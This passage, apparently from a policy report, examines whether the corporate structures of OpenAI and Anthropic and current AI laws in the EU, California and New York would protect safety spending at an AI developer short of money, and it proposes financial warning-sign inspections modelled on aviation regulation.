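OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Directors of an ordinary company work mainly for its shareholders. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so people endangered by a safety cut cannot. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

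Each company also has a separate body that chooses some or all of its directors. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares, and the plan was for them to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They don't set budgets, so if the board cut safety spending, their remedy would be to replace directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. If that is still true after the listing, the founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, could probably block such a change or do much to bring one about.

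OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this is the strongest protection at any AI developer. But it is uncertain whether cutting the testing budget would count as a safety question or as ordinary management. The two boards also had nearly the same members when the structure took effect, and the foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares, so it too would lose money if the company slowed down.

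Neither structure has yet faced a cash shortage. The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. The board had the legal power to do so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the dismissal endangered a share sale that many of them expected to profit from. Within days, the board agreed to reinstate him. At a company that needed new funding to survive, investors could apply similar pressure by refusing to invest.

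Even with these structures, a board that wants to protect safety spending still has to find the money. The structures also restrain shareholders more than lenders. In a bankruptcy, creditors are paid before shareholders, and a court could approve a plan that gave creditors the company and cancelled the existing shares. The trust and the foundation might then lose their power to choose directors.

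### What AI laws require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act, which allows fines from August 2026 | Board must oversee whether staff, money and computing power suit the risks |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No minimum, but large developers must follow their published safety frameworks |
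| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No minimum; similar duties to California's |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026, without penalties | No computing power reserved for safety |

Only the EU code deals directly with resources. It would be hard to enforce against a developer short of money, because there is no agreed level of "appropriate" resources and a board could argue that a smaller budget was still enough. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.1 billion for OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only its safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, although the AI Act still applies to both.

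California's law binds a developer to its safety framework until the developer changes it. A company that wanted to save money could weaken its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing about every seven minutes in the year from October 2026.

None of these rules requires a regulator to check whether a developer can afford its safety work. SB 53 uses a company's revenue only to decide whether the company is large enough to be covered. New York is placing its AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, but the act's main duties concern safety plans and incidents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does review Anthropic's accounts, but it does so to protect investors.

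An AI regulator could copy the aviation system at little cost, since the warning signs would be similar: postponed tests, departures from safety teams, late payments to cloud companies or a failed funding round. A regulator could have seen several of these at OpenAI in 2026. The FAA's experience suggests that the regulator should write down in advance which signs require an inspection, and hire people who can read a balance sheet.
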